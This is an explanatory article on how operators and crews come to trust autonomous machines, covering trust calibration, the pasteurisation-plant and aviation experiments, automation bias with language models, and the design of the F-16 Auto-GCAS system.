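# How Crews and Operators Decide Whether to Trust an Autonomous Machine

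## What does it mean to trust a machine at work?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It concerns how pilots, soldiers, plant controllers and, more recently, software developers decide whether to let a machine act on its own or take over from it. For example, a soldier in a supply convoy might be supervising a self-driving truck when it approaches an object on the road and does not slow down. The truck's software may have correctly classed the object as harmless, or its sensors may have missed it. The soldier has perhaps three seconds to decide whether to stop the truck, and no way to find out which is true. Stopping is also risky, because a halted convoy is an easy target.

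The soldier is an operator, a person who uses, supervises or can override a machine as part of a job. Under this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Armed forces have long worked this way. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) lists aircraft autopilots, missile guidance and highly automated missile defence among the older military systems under human supervision. The Patriot, one of these missile defence systems, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Many operators also belong to a crew, a small group whose members have different roles and depend on one another and the machine to carry out a shared task.

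People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work starts from, describes airline pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control while it flew their Airbus into the ground. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that their automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

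### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. An operator who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would hurt them. Reliance is the operator's behavior, either letting the machine act or following its advice. Reliability is a property of the machine alone and measures how often it performs correctly under stated conditions.

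How well a machine works depends a good deal on the conditions. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. According to Konaev and colleagues, its software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but coped badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. Engineers call a machine brittle when it works well in ordinary cases but fails in unusual or ambiguous ones. Operational tests, in which the intended users try a system under realistic conditions, are meant partly to expose brittleness.

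How much an operator relies on a machine can easily differ from how much they trust it. A soldier who trusts an autonomous truck may still stop it because an officer has ordered a halt, or may leave it alone despite distrusting it because the radio needs answering. Lee and See explain such cases with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence. The operator's intentions also depend on workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine, and a shortage of time can keep the operator from acting on them.

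An experimenter who ignores these steps can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose she counts how often pilots engage an autopilot and calls the count "trust". If pilots engage it more when they are busy, she will report that busy pilots trust the autopilot more, although their opinion of it has not changed. The opposite mistake is to assume that people who score high on a trust questionnaire will use the machine.

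Part of the confusion comes from how researchers define trust. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) compares the two definitions that researchers on trust in AI cite most, Lee and See's and one from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. The latter, published in 1995, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention. A driver who sincerely says that a navigation system finds the best route at rush hour, but then stays on the usual road, trusts the system by Lee and See's definition but not by Mayer's. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two by supposing that people weigh how trustworthy a machine seems against the risk they see in the situation, and form an intention from that comparison.

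People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found a low average correlation between them across people. In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual use.

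A US Army laboratory study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), has since looked for the link among professionals. Seventeen Army aviators managed four simulated flying tasks at once and could use automation for each. They completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. They filled in one trust questionnaire beforehand and another after every trial. Neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation, and they used it about equally at both levels of reliability. The type of task mattered far more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to engage the automation when they rated their workload as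 high. With only 17 people and five-minute trials, the lack of an effect is weak evidence by itself, and the aviators had little time to notice how reliable the automation was. Still, the result agrees with Patton and Wickens's larger body of data.

In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited teaching staff with more expertise than AI systems but turned to the AI more often because asking it was socially easier.

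Trust can still affect reliance. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust affects what operators do only when they have a clear choice and when depending on the machine carries some risk. A laboratory task with nothing at stake may therefore understate how much trust influences an operator whose life is at risk.

### Performance, process and purpose

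Lee and See sort the information on which an operator's trust must rest into three categories. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. The soldier might trust the truck because it has stopped for forty obstacles this month (performance), because an engineer has explained how it detects objects (process), or because the manufacturer built it for exactly this kind of road (purpose).

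These categories match the ability, integrity and benevolence that earlier researchers had found people look for in one another. People also use what they know about one category to guess at another. A soldier who has seen the truck brake for forty obstacles will guess at how it detects them, and the guess may be wrong. If all forty were other vehicles, the soldier has little evidence of how the truck would respond to a fallen branch. Lee and See argue that trust is fairly stable when it rests on several categories and fragile when it rests on only one. Operators also learn about the categories in different orders. A newcomer often has a manual that states the machine's purpose but no experience of its performance, so trust may begin as something close to faith and change with experience.

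### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust can be strong and well supported but still wrong for the situation. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust is called overtrust when it exceeds the machine's capability and distrust when it falls short.

Calibration alone is a crude standard, so researchers also consider resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who trusts a machine that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. A soldier whose trust has high functional specificity may trust an autonomous truck's steering but doubt its object detection. If the soldier's trust also has high temporal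 specificity, it falls when fog comes down and recovers when the fog lifts.

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on a machine where it is not good enough. One cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to report. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse largely on false alarms, meaning warnings or interventions when there was no danger, and they trace many false alarms to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose that danger arises in one flight hour out of 1,000, and that an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous hours and 5% of safe ones. Over 1,000 hours, the crew will hear about 50 false alarms and one true one. A crew that starts to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will probably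 miss the true one.

They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without considering how it will affect the people who must work with it, and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad decision may stem from an earlier design decision.

Wisniewski and colleagues object that matching trust to a machine's capability is not enough for a good decision. An operator can judge the machine correctly and still rely on it wrongly, for example because they underrate their own skill. The right choice depends on whether the machine or the operator would do better at that moment.

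### Why the average level of trust is not enough

A made-up example shows how much depends on that comparison. Suppose 90% of cases are routine and 10% are unusual, and the machine is brittle, meaning it does better than the operator in routine cases but worse in unusual ones.

| Who decides | Routine cases (90%) | Unusual cases (10%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 95% right | 60% right | 91.5% right |
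| Always the operator | 90% right | 80% right | 89% right |
| Machine in routine cases, operator in unusual ones | 95% right | 80% right | 93.5% right |

An operator who switches correctly between using the machine and deciding alone is right 93.5% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%). In 1,000 decisions, that operator makes 65 errors, compared with 85 for one who always uses the machine and 110 for one who never does.

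Two operators might both rely on the machine in 90% of cases. One switches correctly and gets 93.5% right. The other takes over in a random tenth of cases and gets 91.25%, slightly worse than leaving the machine alone. Yet they might well give the same answers to a trust questionnaire. Changing how often a random switcher relies on the machine only moves the result between 89% and 91.5%. To do better, the operator has to recognise which kind of case each one is.

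An operator can improve on the machine without recognizing every unusual case, but needless interventions can cancel the gain because routine cases are so common. An operator who spots every unusual case and takes over only in those gains 2 percentage points over the machine alone. Taking over in every routine case would lose 4.5 points, so the gain disappears once the operator takes over in about 44% of them. For an operator who spots only half of the unusual cases, it disappears at about 22%.

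Operators may also be most inclined to rely on the machine in unusual cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how people who find a task hard may defer to automation even when they would tell cases apart better alone, a habit that Wickens and Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". Obvious machine errors can instead make people rely on the machine less.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, adopts a stricter standard than switching by type of case. Under its definition, people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, the operator who switches correctly still over-relies in the 45 routine cases per 1,000 where the machine errs. If machine and operator err independently, at least one of them is right in 98.75%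 of cases, so there is room for improvement in principle. But an operator with no sign that a routine case differs from the others does nothing unreasonable by relying on the machine. The stricter standard seems better suited to judging whether a display gives people enough information to detect an error than to judging the person who missed it. Researchers have also applied it mostly to novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments.

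### Is "trust" the right word for a tool?

One can object that the idea of trust is unnecessary here, since a carpenter expects a saw to cut without considering whether it is loyal. Lee and See take this objection seriously, because trust between people depends heavily on loyalty, goodwill and shared values, and automation has no intentions of its own. When people trust each other, each person also knows that the other is forming an opinion and may behave better because of it, but the soldier's opinion gives the truck no such incentive.

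They reply that designers have intentions even if machines do not, and that an operator can ask whether the designers meant the machine for this job. People also respond to computers socially, often without deciding to. In research by Nass and Lee, people tended to like software with a manner similar to their own. Phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed more to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed more to submissive ones.

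An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared trust in people and machines more directly. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when the pump's performance declined. But participants' trust was a better predictor of whether they handed control to the machine than of whether they handed it to the supposed colleague. With the colleague, it also mattered how trustworthy participants thought they appeared. The experimenters suggest that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but bear all of it when they work with a machine.

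The reply succeeds, I think it is fair to say of Lee and See's case, only as a claim about people.

"Trust" can describe an attitude that operators really hold toward a machine, but their having that attitude is no reason to think the machine is loyal. An operator who infers loyalty from their own trust has a bad reason for relying on the machine.

### From fixed automation to AI agents

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* recounts that research on trust in automation grew from the 1980s, when automation became both common and complex. The research typically studied autopilots and plant controllers, which follow rules that engineers wrote down. An operator could learn the rules, or at least learn where they stopped working.

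Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data, so there may be no written rule for the operator to learn. A good record is also a less reliable guide to how the system will perform in new conditions, because nobody can list in advance all the cases in which it will fail. Konaev and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had studied trust in such systems much less than trust in older automation. In many of the newer experiments, an AI system recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Chiou and Lee returned to the subject in *Trusting Automation* (2023) to address increasingly capable automation and flatter workplace hierarchies.

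Software agents, which pursue a task over many steps, come closer to being colleagues. Synthetic agents come closest, since they fill crew roles that people would otherwise fill. According to Konaev and colleagues, the US Department of Defense wants machines that can anticipate their human teammates' intentions and adapt to their condition. Such a machine would form expectations about its operator, as the operator does about it, which would weaken part of Lee and See's contrast between machines and people.

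## How does an operator form and revise a judgement of a machine?

An operator usually has some opinion of a machine before using it, and revises that opinion as the machine works or fails. Much of the evidence comes from experiments by Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray in the 1980s and early 1990s, which used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Volunteers ran the plant over many sessions, chose between automatic and manual control, and rated their trust while the experimenters introduced faults.

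### Before the first run

An operator's expectations of a machine before she uses it come partly from her general attitude to machines and partly from what colleagues have told her. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that gossip could cancel the effect if it made false alarms sound rarer than they were.

People who are inclined to trust automation can still monitor it carefully. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people were about automation, then had them watch for failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the failures, while people with low scores detected only 18.7%. This may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what the machine does.

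People who first encounter a machine while it is unreliable tend to trust and use it less, even after it improves. Expecting a machine to be perfect can also lead people to reject it. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people may stop using a machine once they discover that it makes mistakes.

Psychologists disagree about which belief about a machine comes first. Muir expected trust in machines to develop as it does between romantic partners, who first find each other predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in how the other will behave in new situations. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability.

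This result has not held up well. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust, including at the start. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also found that faith was not the best predictor. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists that attempt as a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*.

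The new result also has a weakness. The dependability question asked how far operators could "count on the pump to do its job", which is nearly the same as asking whether they trusted it. Their answers to the two questions might well agree for that reason alone.

### Routine success

In the rebuilt plant, raw milk flows from a main vat to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, while cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator controls the heating by hand, but she can either set the pump rate herself or leave the pump on automatic. Her job is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty, which would shut down the plant. Jieun Lee required at least eight training sessions before the main experiment, so the students had plenty of time to see the pump work.

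Trust generally rises while a machine runs without errors. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. Both they and John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it. An operator who seldom checks a machine may miss occasional faults, so trust can keep growing despite them.

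Operators are also more likely to miss automation failures when they have other duties. In one experiment, people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several tasks at once, those with highly reliable automation became worse at noticing when it failed. The same happened in later experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Ten minutes of manual control partway through a session substantially improved detection afterwards.

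However, an operator who misses a failure is not necessarily complacent. Moray argued that a sensible operator balances the effort of looking against the probability of a fault. If the pump fails once a month and the heater needs constant adjustment, she should spend most of her time on the heater, and she will sometimes miss a pump fault. To call her complacent, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than she should have.

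### The first fault

The pump eventually develops a fault, and Jieun Lee reproduced two kinds from the original experiments. In one, the pump always delivered 10% more than the operator requested. In the other, its output varied randomly around the request, with a standard deviation of 2%. The display could be wrong in similar ways, so the operator might have a good pump with a misleading display, or the reverse.

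In the original experiments, a small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one. An operator can work around a constant fault. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, she can request 91 litres when she wants 100. She can't correct for random errors this way. For the same reason, people are willing to rely on a faulty machine when they know about the fault beforehand.

The replication supports this only in part. Errors in the pump had no significant effect on the students' overall trust, but errors in the display did. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. Only nine students contributed to this comparison, because three others had let the plant shut down. The random pump error may also have been too small for the students to notice.

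Trust takes time to respond to a fault. In John Lee's experiments the effect was spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. A simple equation describes this kind of change:

T(t) = T\* + (T₀ − T\*)e^(−t/τ)

Here T₀ is the operator's trust when performance changes, T\* is the level where her trust would eventually settle, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly she adjusts. Suppose her trust is 80 out of 100, a faulty pump would eventually lower it to 40, and τ is three trials. Her trust is about 69 after one trial and 55 after three. If an engineer then repairs the pump and the settling level returns to 80, her trust is only about 71 after three more trials. Because she adjusts slowly, she trusts the faulty pump too much and the repaired pump too little.

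Operators in Lee and Moray's plant did not fully regain their earlier trust. One likely reason is that an operator who has taken over the pump cannot see how well the automatic controller would be running it. Trust recovers faster when people keep using the machine. In a driving simulator, average trust in an automated car fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale after the car malfunctioned and made a safe stop, but returned to 5.7 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. In a follow-up experiment, trust did not fall significantly among drivers who had learned beforehand why malfunctions happen and had practised dealing with one. The stop did no harm in either experiment, so these drivers had less reason to lose trust than survivors of a crash would.

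### Trust compared with self-confidence

Losing some trust in the pump does not by itself tell the operator to take over, since she might do worse. John Lee therefore asked operators to rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. His account of their choices comes roughly to this rule:

use the automatic controller if trust − self-confidence > personal threshold

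The threshold allows for people who favour automatic or manual control regardless of their ratings. Two operators who trust the machine equally can still behave differently if their self-confidence differs. Suppose both have a threshold of zero and their trust falls from 70 to 50. The one whose self-confidence is 40 will leave the pump on automatic, and the one whose self-confidence is 60 will take over.

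Lee's statistical model, which combined trust, self-confidence and these individual biases over time, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. These figures are high for a study of behaviour, but they include the contribution of the individual biases, so they do not measure the effect of trust alone.

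Evidence from driving supports the idea that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one, presumably because they were surer of finding their own way. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Liu, Fuld and Wickens built automation that copied each participant's own performance, and participants still had more confidence in themselves even though the automation was exactly as good as they were.

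A small initial difference in trust between two operators can grow. The one who trusts the pump slightly more leaves it on automatic, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other takes over and learns nothing further about it. Jieun Lee's results fit this pattern. With no faults in the plant, students kept the pump on automatic for an average of 64% of the time, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. The maximum possible with that average is about 48, so in most runs the students must have used almost entirely automatic or almost entirely manual control, rather than deciding case by case when the machine was good enough.

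### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

Some machines only warn the operator, who must decide what to do both when the alarm sounds and when it is silent. Researchers following Meyer call acting on an alarm "compliance" and use "reliance" only for doing nothing while the machine is silent.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance. An operator who checks an alarm and finds nothing responds more slowly to the next one. Misses mainly reduce reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense. An operator who learns that the detector has missed a threat starts watching for threats herself, which leaves less attention for her other work.

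The effects are not completely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, probably because false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Each false alarm interrupts the operator and shows her at once that the machine was wrong, while she may never find out about a miss.

The flight alarm described earlier was usually false because danger was rare. A detector with a much lower false-alarm rate can have the same problem. Suppose that it catches 95% of threats, raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, and meets one threat per 1,000 cases. In 100,000 cases, it would produce these results:

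| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Silence | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 8.7%. Catching every threat would raise the share only to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, or threats would have to be about ten times as common.

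Yet the alarms are informative. An alarm raises the probability of a threat from 0.1% to 8.7%, and silence lowers it to about one in 20,000. If a response always prevents the harm, the operator should respond whenever the harm would be more than about 11.5 times as bad as responding. That usually justifies a quick look at a screen, but it may not justify shooting at the supposed threat, since 91% of alarms are false.

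Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector is right in 99.0% of cases, but a broken detector that never sounded would be right in 99.9%. An operator who hears "99% accurate" and then finds that most alarms are false may think someone misled her, although both are true.

### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Psychologists have found that people abandon good algorithms after seeing them err, and that people follow automation even when it is plainly wrong. Both findings can be true because they come from different conditions.

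Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

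Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used a simulated flight task. All participants had gauges that were always correct, and some also had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with about 3% for participants without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, most participants followed the aid.

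The most important difference is probably whether people saw the errors. Dietvorst's participants received feedback showing how far off the model had been. Skitka's participants could detect the aid's errors only by checking the gauges while busy with other tasks. An error cannot lower an operator's trust if she doesn't notice it. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) adds some support for this explanation. Its participants, who had not watched the algorithm fail, gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

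The type of decision also matters. Dietvorst's participants chose one forecaster for a whole series of forecasts, so rejecting the model took no more effort than accepting it. Skitka's participants had to check each event separately, which always took more effort than following the aid. Aversion is more likely when errors are obvious and the alternative takes little effort, and automation bias is more likely when errors are hidden and checking takes effort. This explanation is an inference from comparing experiments that differed in many ways.

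Experience with AI may also affect how far an operator trusts a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more still. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, whereas an air-defence crew has training, colleagues and far more to lose.

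### What Army aviators did when they were busy

In the pasteurisation experiments, trust was correlated with use, but Ranes and colleagues found no such link among the 17 Army aviators described earlier. The aviators' general attitudes to automation did predict the trust they reported after each trial.

The study may contradict the older results less than it seems to. Each trust rating covered the automation as a whole, but the aviators chose to automate target tracking in 51 of 68 trials and system monitoring in only 24. A single rating for the whole system cannot explain this difference between tasks. Ranes and colleagues also did not measure the aviators' confidence in doing each task by hand, so the results do not test whether people compare trust with self-confidence.

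The aviators used 70% and 90% reliable automation to a similar extent, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that people learn from performance. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both good enough for such demanding tasks. The trials may also have been too short. In a driving simulation with 16 people and longer trials, drivers used reliable and unreliable automation about equally for roughly the first 50 seconds, then used the unreliable kind much less. By the end, they had used reliable speed control 77% of the time and unreliable speed control 43%. Those drivers also had fewer functions to compare and could see their score fall.

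Workload had a clearer effect on what the aviators did. The software prompted them to switch on the automation when their performance dropped below a threshold. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted the prompt and 15.9 when they did not. They kept the automation on longer when they had chosen it themselves than when they had accepted a prompt. This might be because people value control, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, or because the aviators chose automation themselves for the tasks in which they wanted it most.

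Aviators' task scores were about one point higher on average in trials with 10% more automation use, although some of that gain was the automation's own performance. Using more automation did not make the work feel easier, plausibly because the aviators kept supervising the tasks they had handed over. That would be reassuring, given what happens when operators stop checking.

### Does one bad drone spoil trust in the others?

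An operator who supervises several machines has to decide what one machine's failure means for the rest. When one unreliable member makes people lose trust in a whole group, researchers call it the "pull-down effect". Earlier studies found this effect in laboratory tasks.

US Air Force researchers tested the pull-down effect on thirteen experienced fighter pilots. Joseph Lyons and colleagues published the experiment as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, and Dolan (2024) describes it in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. The pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator, and four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone. In each scenario, a pilot watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target.

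The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when one of the others was unreliable, but the unreliable drone did increase their workload. Lyons and colleagues also gave some drones different names and apparent capabilities, expecting that this might help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

The pasteurisation studies had likewise found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But the drone experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons himself told Dolan that the result needed replication. The task may also have encouraged pilots to judge each drone separately, because it required them to look for errors in each one.

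A pilot with four drones is not always right to judge each one separately. If one drone fails because of a damaged sensor, the pilot has little reason to doubt the others, but if it fails because of an error in software that all four share, the others may fail in the same conditions. A pilot who went on trusting them would then be too confident. The pilot needs to know why the drone failed, and watching its behaviour may not reveal that.

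### Do the older results hold for language models?

People who use a language model also have to judge when to rely on it, and they readily show automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had trained in the use of AI and were free to ignore the advice.

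Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and let them consult a chatbot. The experimenters secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answers were correct. In the first experiment, participants did about 25 percentage points better than people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. Payment and feedback in a later experiment did not remove the pattern.

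If those effects stayed the same at every level of reliability, the chatbot would raise average scores whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40). People could therefore gain from a chatbot even if they couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Researchers planted the errors in both experiments, so the results are evidence of how people respond to wrong advice, but they provide little evidence of how often current models give it.

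The balance between trust and self-confidence also seems to matter with generative AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more. This resembles the finding that operators check trusted automation less, but the survey relied on self-reports.

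The main difference between judging a pump and judging a language model is the information people have to go on, because only the language model can offer a persuasive explanation. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Their judgements improved when the experimenters reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

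A language model's errors most resemble the plant's random faults, since it may answer one question well and a similar one badly. Such faults damaged trust most in the original experiments, where operators had a display, a score and many sessions to notice them. Someone who asks a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer often has none of these. They may keep trusting it because nothing they look at shows that it is wrong, which is also why Skitka's participants followed the aid.

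## Why did fighter pilots accept a system that takes the controls?

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up or be concentrating on a target. In a hard turn, acceleration can drain blood from the pilot's brain until they pass out. According to US Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

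The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes the controls when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it away and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and the Air Force began using it on F-16s in September 2014. The aviators and plant operators described so far could choose when to hand a task to a machine, but Auto-GCAS takes over without input from the pilot. Most of the evidence suggests that fighter pilots accepted the system, even though they learn to rely on themselves.

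### Thirty years of development

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, trace the system to 1984, when engineers began work on an experimental F-16. The first version used a radar altimeter and covered only part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres. Versions from the early 1990s instead compared the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. By 1996 the Air Force's money had run out, and the team looked abroad for partners. Sweden joined, and in 1997 the partners used flight tests to decide how early the system could act. A version that covered the F-16's full range of speeds and manoeuvres followed in 1998.

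Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* recounts that the Air Force halted the programme because of data on disoriented pilots flying into terrain. A new analysis of accident statistics later rescued it. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel, pilot and physician, found that the study he had received left out the flying hours needed to calculate an accident rate. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would save $65 in aircraft.

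The same year, the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A business case from 2005–06 found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed despite many warning systems, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. Supporters of Auto-GCAS still had to present it as an aid to combat as well as to safety. People interviewed by Koltai, Ho and colleagues for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* said that combat systems often got money first, and that some people in the Air Force thought good pilots did not fly into the ground. Final testing ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

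### Why warnings were not enough

Warning systems have prevented many crashes in aviation, as Niedober and colleagues acknowledge, but they had serious weaknesses in fighters. They often sounded when the pilot had the aircraft under control, and pilots turned them off. Because danger is rare, most alerts from even an accurate system will be false, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A warning is also useless to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may misunderstand it or make the wrong manoeuvre.

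Niedober and colleagues add an argument about timing. Earlier research had found that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. But the 1997 flight tests indicated that pilots consider a recovery premature if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A warning that leaves two seconds to react therefore comes half a second too early for pilots. On this reasoning, no improvement in sensors or maps could produce a warning that was useful without being a nuisance. An automatic recovery can begin later because it doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time.

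This argument holds only if pilots are as impatient with a warning as they are with a recovery. They might tolerate a sound at two seconds but object to losing the controls then. Warnings also sometimes work. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016 who was descending at 9,400 feet per minute without realising it. An alert sounded, and the pilot recovered by hand. The better reason to automate the recovery is that some pilots can't respond to even a well-timed warning.

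### Three rules, in order of priority

The designers followed three rules, in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, so it must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not impede the pilot, who has to be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation. Third, it must avoid collisions.

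Auto-GCAS's designers ranked preventing crashes below everything else the system must do. When the rules conflict, they would rather it miss some crashes than take the controls from a pilot who does not need help. A miss also does less harm than it would with many other machines, because a pilot who flies exactly as they would without Auto-GCAS would have crashed anyway. But this defence fails if the pilot takes extra risks because the system is there.

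### How pilots set the nuisance budget

To follow the second rule, the engineers had to know when a pilot would consider an automatic recovery unnecessary. Earlier efforts had measured this by height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team used time instead.

Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their comfort limit. They rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers compared each pilot's limit with the last moment at which the aircraft, at maximum performance, could still clear the ground. They called the interval between the two the nuisance budget. A single equation with a maximum of 1.5 seconds approximated the results.

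Suppose a jet is flying toward a ridge and must begin its recovery within 10 seconds to clear it. The system can take over after 8.5 seconds without annoying the pilot. If it takes over after 7 seconds, the pilot will probably feel that they had the situation under control.

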